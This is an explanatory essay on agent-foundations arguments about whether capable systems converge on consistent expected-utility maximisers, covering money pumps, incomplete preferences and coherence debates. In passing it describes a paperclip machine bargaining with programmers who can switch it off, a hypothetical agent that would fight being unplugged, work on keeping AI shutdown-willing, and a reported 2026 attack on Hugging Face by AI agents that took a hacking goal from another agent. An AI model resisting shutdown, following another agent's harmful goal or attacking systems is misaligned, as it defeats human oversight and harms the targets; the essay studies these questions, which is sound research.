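# Do powerful optimisers converge on one consistent goal-directed agent, and can non-optimisers last alongside them?

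## The three claims and the ideas they rest on

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that studies what it means for any system to have a goal, what makes one system better than another at reaching its goals, and what happens to a goal-seeking system once it can rewrite itself. The field takes much of its mathematics from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices ought to fit together. Three linked claims in this field concern what eventually happens to powerful systems.

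The first claim is that sufficiently capable systems will become, or build, consistent expected-utility maximisers. An expected-utility maximiser chooses as if picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. The second claim is that a non-optimising system can last among optimisers only if it has optimisation power itself. The third is that two optimisers with different goals will merge into one agent instead of keeping each other in check.

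If all three claims hold, the long-run outcome is a single consistent agent, and no system without optimisation power can last alongside it. But some of the claims could be true while others are false. Maximisers could be common but never merge, and so remain rivals. Two agents could merge into one whose preferences still have gaps. Other kinds of system could also last in a world full of maximisers, if the maximisers had a use for them.

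### Four routes to convergence

Convergence on consistent maximisers could come about in four ways, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the others.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that systems might converge by changing themselves. His *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work in microeconomics. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) added that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which give each outcome a number. Omohundro argued that they will do this because their goals can conflict. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. Before it acts, the program has to weigh one game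 against the other, and a single numerical scale lets it do so in every case. Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that is present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so a designer who set out to block this one might succeed.

A system might instead stay as it is and build a consistent successor. The builder need not be consistent itself, and human engineers are the obvious example. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, explicitly encodes an objective by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. Levine also notes that the trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when conditions in use differ from those in training.

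A third possibility is that more consistent rivals displace inconsistent agents, without any individual system changing. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started but with less money (a money pump). Levine therefore suggests that competition may, over time, select for agents that are well modelled as maximising something, even if nobody designed them that way. This depends on whether there are rivals that can find the inconsistency and whether the losses are large enough to matter.

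Finally, systems might merge. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips has programmers who can switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once they could no longer switch it off, and the programmers would probably see that. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes and paperclips equal weight, because it expects to make more paperclips that way. One agent now acts on two sets of interests. Its new goal is the result of a bargain that works only if the programmers can tell that the rewrite is real.

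### What an optimiser is

Alex Flint describes an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction. It keeps doing so even when something disturbs it along the way.

A short program that computes the square root of two has all of these parts. It holds a guess x and repeatedly moves it in small steps downhill on the function (x² − 2)², whose slope is 4x(x² − 2). At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the program raises its guess; at x = 1.9 the slope is about 12, so the program lowers it. If someone uses a debugger to change the guess from 1.3 to 1.9, the program still ends at 1.414. If they change it to −1, the program ends at −1.414, because the disturbance has pushed the guess out of the basin.

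A team building a house behaves in the same way. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back in the morning. By contrast, if someone nudges a billiard ball while the balls are moving, they come to rest somewhere else, with no tendency to return to the old arrangement.

The property comes in degrees. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley unless a barrier stops it. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, it can lift the ball over the barrier, so the valley with the robot copes with more kinds of disturbance than the valley alone. But the robot also adds a weakness, because a tiny change to its code could make it carry the ball uphill.

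Many people think it is too generous to count a ball in a valley as an optimiser, and a metal bar whose temperature evens out would seem to qualify too. *Defining optimization*, a short research note, says that no formal definition is generally accepted. It counts the ball as an optimiser but treats agents as the more interesting class. It also lists the bottle cap as a hard case, because screwing on the cap sharply narrows where the water can go, yet few people would call the cap an optimiser.

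It is also hard to say which part of a system does the optimising. In a tree, for example, no single part optimises the rest. *Optimizer*, a companion note, offers a test. If two states of the world differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimisation, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. By this test, the robot is responsible for getting the ball past the barrier.

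### Measuring optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure of how strongly a system narrows outcomes. List the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's preferences, and count those at least as good as the one the system reached. Then:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

An agent that reaches the single best of 1,024 outcomes scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. An agent that lands among the best 1,024 of 1,048,576 outcomes also scores 10 bits, because the share is still 1 in 1,024. Each further bit halves that share. A random pick would do as well as a 10-bit agent about once in 1,024 tries.

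Readers found cases where the measure gives odd results. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked about a string of ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so producing either scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Writing a pleasant song of the same length scores lower, because many more strings would count as success. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the shortcut at once. For a search process that could only try strings and check them, producing the uniform string would be harder than producing the song.

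Another reader imagined a machine whose only aim is to stop a particular coin from landing heads. The machine can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its search for any sign that it was tricked.

The coin machine is the more serious problem for the three claims, which concern systems that compete for control of the world. A score in bits measures how narrow the result is relative to a chosen list of outcomes, so comparing two optimisers in bits makes sense only over the same list. The score leaves out effort, resources and how much of the world the system changes on the way. It also depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several proposed measures, compares an agent's results with a default distribution, which is what to expect if the agent does nothing or takes some standard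 action.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An optimiser in Flint's sense need not be an expected-utility maximiser. Expected-utility theory is about rankings of gambles, and a tree has a target but no such ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has probability 0.6. She assigns utility 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order.

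Decision theorists measure those distances with lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until she likes the lottery and Bangkok equally. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

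This works only if her preferences hang together. In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions, usually given as four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. A donor, for instance, has some ranking, or a tie, between teaching two people to read and helping two people live to sixty.
- Transitivity: if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam.
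- Continuity: for any middling option, some lottery between a better and a worse one is exactly as good. People who cross a road to pick up $10 accept a minuscule chance of death for a modest gain.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both sides, at the same odds, leaves the preference alone. If Cardiff beats Bangkok, a coin toss between Cardiff and staying home beats a coin toss between Bangkok and staying home.

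Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent, or consistent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ L(o)u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)u(o),

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities that the lotteries L and M give to outcome o. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit: any au + b with a above zero represents the same preferences.

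People do not reliably satisfy the axioms. In a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, one of 100 tickets is drawn. Option A pays $2,400 on every ticket. Option B pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people choose A. If the prize on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, A pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and B pays $2,500 on 33. Many people then prefer B, and the switch violates independence because both options changed in the same way. Whether the switch is a mistake is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the idea that expected-utility theory covers all rational preferences. The others are infinite value, goods with no common measure, and imprecise probabilities.

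### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes preferences that already satisfy the axioms. It doesn't involve capability, so it cannot show by itself that more powerful systems come to satisfy the axioms. The argument for that has to come from one of the four routes.

The theorem establishes that a coherent agent behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of u, but it does not reveal the agent's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several philosophers' objection that a utility function can represent an agent that does not have one. The same agent also fits other descriptions, including some on which it has incoherent beliefs and fails to maximise expected utility. The theorem also leaves the content of u open, so a person who would die to save their child can be as coherent as a miser.

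The classical picture also assumes unlimited computation, which Levine considers a serious drawback. The agent has to update its beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of possible futures, which any real system could only approximate.

### Products of optimisation, optimisers, and things that fit a formula

Three properties are easy to confuse: being a product of optimisation, being an optimiser, and being describable as maximising a utility function. A car is a product of optimisation, because its engineers searched a vast space of designs for one that works well. Yudkowsky uses a Toyota Corolla as his example of an "optimized" object. But the car does not steer the world anywhere by itself, whereas the square-root program does steer within its small domain. A coin that always lands heads is neither optimised nor an optimiser, though one could write down a utility function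 that ranks heads highest and say the coin always maximises it. Yudkowsky replies that "the coin always comes up heads" is already the shorter description. Describing a system in terms of optimisation is useful when an observer can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take to get there.

A thermostat is a borderline case. It keeps a room at a set temperature despite draughts and open doors. But if its output were wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as Levine imagines, it would respond to a cooling room by cooling it further. Its ability to maintain the set temperature therefore depends on the rest of the machinery staying the same. Even for more capable systems, behaviour alone is not enough to identify the goal, because the same actions are consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world.

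In the second claim, a non-optimiser is a system that does not choose by searching for the maximum of an objective, even if someone could later fit a function to its choices. Optimisation power concerns what a system brings about rather than how it chooses, so a system could hold the world to a narrow set of outcomes without any internal search, much as a tree does. If this were impossible, the second claim would contradict itself.

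### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claims. Proofs such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's are certain, but only given their axioms. Population models calculate which types spread when maximisers compete with other types under stated rules, so their relevance depends on how closely those rules resemble real competition. Experiments on AI models can measure whether a system's choices are consistent and whether consistency grows with capability, but only in systems built so far.

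Observed cases lack controls, but they involve real stakes and real rivals. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Levine, they got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human, and investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning to study how they carried out the attack. The case is evidence that a goal can spread through a group of agents without a human setting it. One attack is too narrow a sample of behaviour to show whether any of those agents had consistent preferences across the rest of its choices.

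## Does avoiding losses force a system to maximise expected utility?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no reason to expect capable systems to satisfy its axioms. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both argued that we should expect this because violating the axioms is wasteful. In 2008 Omohundro argued that a system whose choices fit no utility function has vulnerabilities that make it lose resources and gain nothing in return. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that many separate mathematical results support the same conclusion, that an agent must be giving up something it wants if it does not act as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities.

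Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. An agent that does not fit the description of an expected-utility maximiser will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable agents will fit the description of an expected-utility maximiser.

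### Paying to go round in circles

Money pumps make the first premise plausible. Suppose an agent starts with vanilla ice cream and $10. It prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and will pay $1 for each swap to a flavour it prefers.

| Trade | Price | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla for strawberry | $1 | Strawberry and $9 |
| Strawberry for chocolate | $1 | Chocolate and $8 |
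| Chocolate for vanilla | $1 | Vanilla and $7 |

The agent wanted each of these trades, but it now has the same ice cream and $3 less. It still prefers strawberry to vanilla, so it will start again, and after three rounds it will have $1 left.

Preferences over gambles can also cost a person money. In the Allais puzzle, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a slightly riskier $2,500, but reverse their choice once both prizes become unlikely. Yudkowsky shows how to exploit this with a switch. Suppose 34 of 100 tickets can win. With the switch at A, all 34 pay $2,400. With the switch at B, 33 of them pay $2,500 and the last pays nothing. The switch starts at A, and the player prefers B, so she pays a cent to move it. The organiser then reveals whether her ticket is among the 34. If it is, A now gives her a certain $2,400 and B gives her a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, so she prefers A and pays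 another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her two cents, or one cent if her ticket was not among the 34.

Both agents could avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it. The player could leave the switch at B whatever she learns, and the ice-cream agent could stop at chocolate. But each would then have to turn down something it wants at the time. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four axioms with such arguments, points out that an agent with cyclic preferences who avoids the loss by planning must at some stage choose against a strict preference.

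Whether the ice-cream agent has lost anything also depends on what its preferences are about. If it cares only about which flavour it ends up with, it has wasted $3, but if it cares about the order in which it tries the flavours, it may have bought exactly what it wanted.

### Whether the theorems support the first premise

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, objected in 2023 that no theorem establishes the first premise. People who make the argument often cite "coherence theorems", and Thornley examined each one.

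Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem involves no trades, so it does not show that an agent that breaks an axiom loses anything. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, but it also starts from axioms and does not involve losses.

Dutch book arguments do involve losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it stays dry. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. An agent is open to such a set of bets if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. But this constrains only its beliefs, so the ice-cream agent could have probabilities that obey these laws and still pay to trade in circles.

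The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose a farmer can plant rice, worth 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one; millet, worth 0 in a wet year and 10 in a dry one; or oats, worth 4 in either. If p is the probability of a wet year, rice has an expected value of 10p and millet 10(1 − p). At least one of these is 5 or more whatever p is, so planting oats never maximises expected value. Tossing a coin between rice and millet gives an expected 5 in either kind of year, which is better than oats in both, so oats are also dominated. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances.

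But the farmer example starts with a number for every harvest. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, and completeness is part of what the coherence argument is supposed to prove. Thornley found the same gap in Omohundro's 2007 attempt to derive expected-utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities. Omohundro ruled out cyclic preferences, then treated the remaining preferences as a complete ranking.

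Many readers objected to Thornley's wording more than to his mathematics. They pointed out that a plain-English summary of a theorem never lists every assumption, and that results connecting losses to consistency do exist. One reader supplied a short example. Let p(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y, and suppose that no round trip has a positive total price. Then

if p(x, y) > 0 and p(y, z) > 0, then p(z, x) < 0,

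because otherwise the trip from x to y to z and back to x would cost the agent money. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes from the start that the agent has a price for every swap. By the end of the exchange the two agreed on the substance: an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility if it is to avoid dominated strategies. Whether a capable agent must have complete preferences was still open.

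Another reader challenged Thornley to describe something powerful that steers the future, does not fit the description of a maximiser and is not dominated. The reader said that a rock would escape the complete class theorem, but only because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock fits the description of an agent that is indifferent between everything, and that such an agent has complete preferences. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that does not rank some pairs of options.

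A third reply, which limits the objection more, is that an AI could satisfy every axiom except in one situation that never comes up. It would not strictly be an expected-utility maximiser, but it would behave like one in practice. Incomplete preferences therefore matter in practice only if the gaps concern choices the system will actually face.

### An agent that leaves some options unranked

Suppose someone is choosing between a career as an accountant (A) and a career as a musician (B), and prefers neither. A-minus is the same accounting career with a salary one dollar lower. She prefers A to A-minus, but losing one dollar doesn't make her prefer B, so she has no preference between A-minus and B either.

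If she had been indifferent between A and B, taking a dollar from A would have made her prefer B, just as someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the other pot as soon as one loses a dollar. A gap in a ranking can remain after such a small loss. The gap also rules out a utility function. If unranked options had equal utility, A and A-minus would both have the same utility as B, yet A has to score higher than A-minus.

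The philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for this case in 1997. The agent starts with A, can trade it for B, and can then trade B for A-minus. It has no preference against either trade, so it may make both and end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

However, nothing forces the agent to make these trades. It can stop at B without acting against its preferences, whereas the ice-cream agent can't stop without doing so. Thornley proposed a policy that guarantees the agent will stop at B, under which it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Since it has given up A, it refuses A-minus.

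The policy never requires an agent to choose something it likes less, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down A and now has to choose between X and Y. If X is worse than A, the policy requires Y. This would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and both remaining options would be worse than the one it turned down. An agent that saw this coming would have chosen A.

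Gustafsson tries to close the gap with a principle of caution, which says that an agent should avoid reaching a choice that could leave it worse off but not better off. Some of Thornley's readers saw no reason to accept this, since the agent can pick the harmless option when it gets there.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved a formal result about such a policy. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. Opportunism is a stronger condition, which requires that the agent never accept a sure loss and never pass up a sure gain. The career-chooser is unexploitable even without a policy, because she can always decline the second trade, but she may still end up with A-minus. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, limits the agent to plans that are acceptable at the time of choosing and then narrows the set further.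 An agent that follows the rule can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid sequences of actions that foreseeably leave it worse off. The proof holds however large or complicated the set of possible trades is.

The rule extends an idea from decision theory. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent, which means they can have gaps but no loop that contains a strict preference. Bradley proves that his choice rule, Strong Maximality, always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences meet this condition. The career-chooser's preferences meet it, unlike the ice-cream agent's.

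A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought that Petersen had avoided losses by giving up much of what made the preferences incomplete. This worry is called trammelling. Each option the agent turns down limits what it may accept later, so after enough choices the agent could behave as if it had a full ranking. The commenter objected that Petersen's rule does all of this narrowing at the first step instead of gradually. If so, the agent's preferences remain formally incomplete, but it carries out one fixed plan.

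### A committee with vetoes

Incomplete preferences can also be naturally interpreted as those of a committee whose members can each veto a change, and this interpretation first seemed to support Thornley's side. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) imagined a two-member committee choosing a pizza, where one member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for pepperoni or for mushroom, and either of those for a pizza with both. If it has pepperoni or mushroom, it will never swap one for the other. It also never pays for a series of trades that returns it to the pizza it started with, because members veto any trade that makes them worse off.

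Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee prefers one option to another when all its members agree. The smallest committee that can represent the preferences has as many members as the preferences have dimensions, which is two in the pizza example.

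Wentworth's main real-world example was financial markets. They are very hard to exploit, yet a market generally has no utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on how wealth is divided among its traders. If a trader who wants copper holds most of the money, the market buys copper. The traders never decide to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. On this view, a group of maximisers can be efficient for as long as it lasts without becoming a maximiser itself.

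Wentworth later changed his mind after the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of a committee with vetoes miss gains they could get by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Their example is another pizza, shared by the two authors. Wentworth and Lorell give these utilities:

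| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

Suppose a quarter of the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both men gave up their vetoes completely, John would do very well, but David would be worse off because he would give up anchovy too often. So John gives up his veto for certain, while David randomises and gives up his with probability 1/3.

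| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives his up; David does with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

The last arrangement leaves the chance of anchovy at 3/4 and turns all the mushroom into pepperoni, so each man expects to gain 0.25.

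The same trick works whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both, as with A, A-minus and B. The members add the missing preferences at random, choosing the odds so that the third option turns up as often as before and the better option replaces the worse one. Once they have done this for every such pattern, the remaining options fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a clear order between groups. Numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell summarise the result as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization."

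### What the contract assumes

While trading in the pizza model, John and David never accept a worse topping now in the hope of swapping it for a better one later, yet they sign the contract entirely for the sake of later trades. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that it fits some real cases, such as a system whose preferences a designer, evolution or a training process has shaped in advance. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that both men expect the same offers. If John and David disagreed about future offers, there might be no odds that both would accept, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement instead.

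Commenters added other conditions. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, the contract has no trade to act on. Irreversible choices raise the same problem, because no contract can trade one person's life for another's and later trade it back. Bargaining may also fail. A theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no scheme can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade.

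Thornley agreed that a committee misses gains if it vetoes trades one at a time, but he objected to this way of choosing. Under his alternative, the Caprice Rule, an agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rejects a sequence if another does at least as well on every member's utility function and better on at least one, and it chooses freely among the rest. If the agent holds mushroom and knows that it can trade first for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it rejects keeping mushroom. It reaches pepperoni without signing a contract, and it still doesn't rank anchovy against mushroom or pepperoni.

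In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth replied that real agents do not know which trades they will get. John and David may have to decide about anchovy before anyone mentions pepperoni. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. If there is an even chance that the pair can later trade anchovy for pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, then trading mushroom for anchovy amounts to an even gamble between pepperoni and anchovy. If they prefer neither that gamble nor mushroom to the other, they may choose either.

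A commenter objected that the agent would be wrong to keep A. Whichever way the chance falls, the gamble yields either something better than A or something unranked against it, and never anything worse. That does look like passing up a free gain. But Thornley showed that the principle behind this objection produces a cycle. Write A-minus and B-minus for slightly worse versions of A and B, and A-plus and B-plus for slightly better ones. By the principle:

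- B beats an even gamble between B-minus and A-plus.
- That gamble beats A.
- A beats an even gamble between A-minus and B-plus.
- That gamble beats B.

An agent that followed the principle would therefore have the kind of preferences that money pumps exploit.

A different principle for gambles avoids this result. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson defend the rule that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the accounting contract and which the music contract, and someone then adds a dollar to one envelope. Francis and Gustafsson hold that the agent must take the envelope with the dollar, since it offers the same even chance of each career plus the money, even though the two envelopes will contain unranked careers whichever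 way the coin lands. Their principle restricts agents with gaps in their preferences, but it does not rule out keeping A in Thornley's example, because keeping A guarantees something at least as good as A, while the gamble gives only a half chance of that.

Thornley also asked who would have a reason to complete the agent's preferences. An agent that knows about a better sequence of trades can take it by following the Caprice Rule. An agent that doesn't know about it has no reason to regret anything. That leaves a far-sighted designer who is setting the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent keeps A with probability p and trades it for B otherwise, and that two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing B would have led to A-plus; in the other, choosing A would have led to B-plus. The agent misses a gain with probability

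0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so giving it a firm preference does not help. If the first situation has probability 0.6, a designer who makes the agent always choose B can reduce the risk to 0.4. Making the agent far-sighted would remove it altogether.

This answers the objection that gaps in an agent's preferences must lead to losses, but Thornley conceded that it does not ensure the gaps last. An agent with no preference between A and B has little reason to resist coming to prefer A, because it would then choose A, which it already had no objection to. He called this "a serious limitation" of his proposal to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to be shut down. He also accepted that an agent following the Caprice Rule moves towards a complete ranking as it turns down more options, although it might take a very long time to get there or never do so.

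### Do capable systems avoid exploitation?

The second premise of the coherence argument is a prediction about machines, whereas Gustafsson's money pumps are meant to show what rationality requires. An agent can have an irrational preference and never lose anything by it, because a money pump needs someone to offer the trades. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines the premise and concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails.

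Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, the other three don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences, although such an agent would still lose money if some of its strict preferences formed a cycle.

Designers may also deliberately give up expected-utility maximisation by building a system that has gaps in its preferences or breaks some other axiom. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI system that learns what a person wants from her choices. If she cannot compare two answers, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat this as irrational. They prove that such a system can lose its reason to defer to her,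 so they let the person's preferences be incomplete. They also have the system treat an instruction to shut down as infinitely more important than its task, which violates continuity.

The premise is more convincing where something punishes losses. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* asked why a short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences would change them, since it gets what it wants at every step. It probably wouldn't, but a market or a training process that penalised its losses could eliminate it. Most such pressures work against systems that lose resources by going in circles. As Wentworth noted in 2019, they usually don't affect whether a system's preferences depend on how it reached its current position. A trading firm that pays for round trips will go bankrupt, but one that refuses to swap copper for tin in either direction may only earn a little less than it could have. Competition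 removes the second firm only if rivals collect the gains it misses and margins are thin enough for the difference to matter.

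## Does maximising utility mean pursuing a goal?

Even if competition or training turned capable systems into expected-utility maximisers, we might learn nothing about their behaviour from that fact alone. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the coherence argument on the grounds that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

The proof is short. Let P be a program that reads everything that has happened so far, x, and returns an action. Define

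f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest f does exactly what P does, whatever P is.

A creature that only twitches gets the top score from f at every moment. If it jerks its left leg after one history and its right leg after another, f gives 1 to each of those jerks and 0 to anything else it could have done. By this standard, nobody can exploit it with a money pump either, because f gives the top score to whatever it does, including giving things away.

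The function needs a small change if scores add up over time. Suppose the creature's battery will last for three more twitches, but one different movement would plug it into the mains and let it twitch a hundred times. Plugging itself in would lose it one point and gain it many more, so the creature would not maximise its total by continuing to twitch. A reader who had co-written a paper with the same construction suggested setting every later score to zero once the creature departs from P.

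A creature that wanted to twitch as much as possible would behave quite differently. It would look for a power supply, and it might fight anyone who tried to unplug it. It is goal-directed, meaning that a short description of its behaviour in terms of a goal predicts what it will do in situations nobody has yet seen. The function f predicts nothing new, because we must already know what P does to work out which action f ranks highest.

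In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Most of the later debate has been about what that connection is.

### Which outcomes the function can rank

Suppose someone pays to fly to Paris and back. If her utility function can rank only snapshots of the world, such as where she is and how much money she has, she has wasted her money. If it can rank whole histories, the holiday may have been worth the money to her. Similarly, the ice-cream agent may have wanted to try the flavours in order.

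Shah's construction relies on this freedom to rank histories. Several readers pointed out that it fails if utility depends only on a snapshot of the world that contains no record of the agent's actions. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies equally well to snapshots and histories, so it gives no reason to restrict utility to snapshots. Snapshots also leave out some things that people plainly want, such as holidays. The claim that a capable system will have a simple utility function over outcomes therefore needs an extra premise about the system.

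The premise also affects how dangerous a mistake in the utility function would be. Shah imagines a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and is slightly wrong because it gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. This mistake will not cause a catastrophe. The usual warnings about slightly wrong utility functions concern errors in a broad concept that the system pursues everywhere.

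Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but says the reasons to expect this are facts about builders and training methods. One defender of the coherence argument, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, replied that training supplies the premise, because a process that penalises going in circles will also eliminate preferences for particular histories. Another reader agreed that this was a good argument, but said the original argument had left out exactly this step.

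### Grace's case for a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible. Consistency may not rule out any behaviour, but it could still make some kinds much more likely. She also argued that an agent's consistency depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on those an observer could invent to explain its actions.

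Her example is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other choose. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second couple have a reason to change what they are doing, and they will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

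Grace applies this to a bot that buys a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access only. If the bot wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs the two differently each time, its own preferences give it a reason to change its policy. One could also say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, in which case it has no such reason.

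Grace expects such a change to leave the agent close to where it started. If the number of blue balls an agent will trade for a red one varies between ten and fifteen, the agent is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. Settling on a rate also wastes less. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and it would have achieved more under any one of them. So an agent that becomes more consistent will usually become more goal-directed too, and will rarely turn into the twitching creature.

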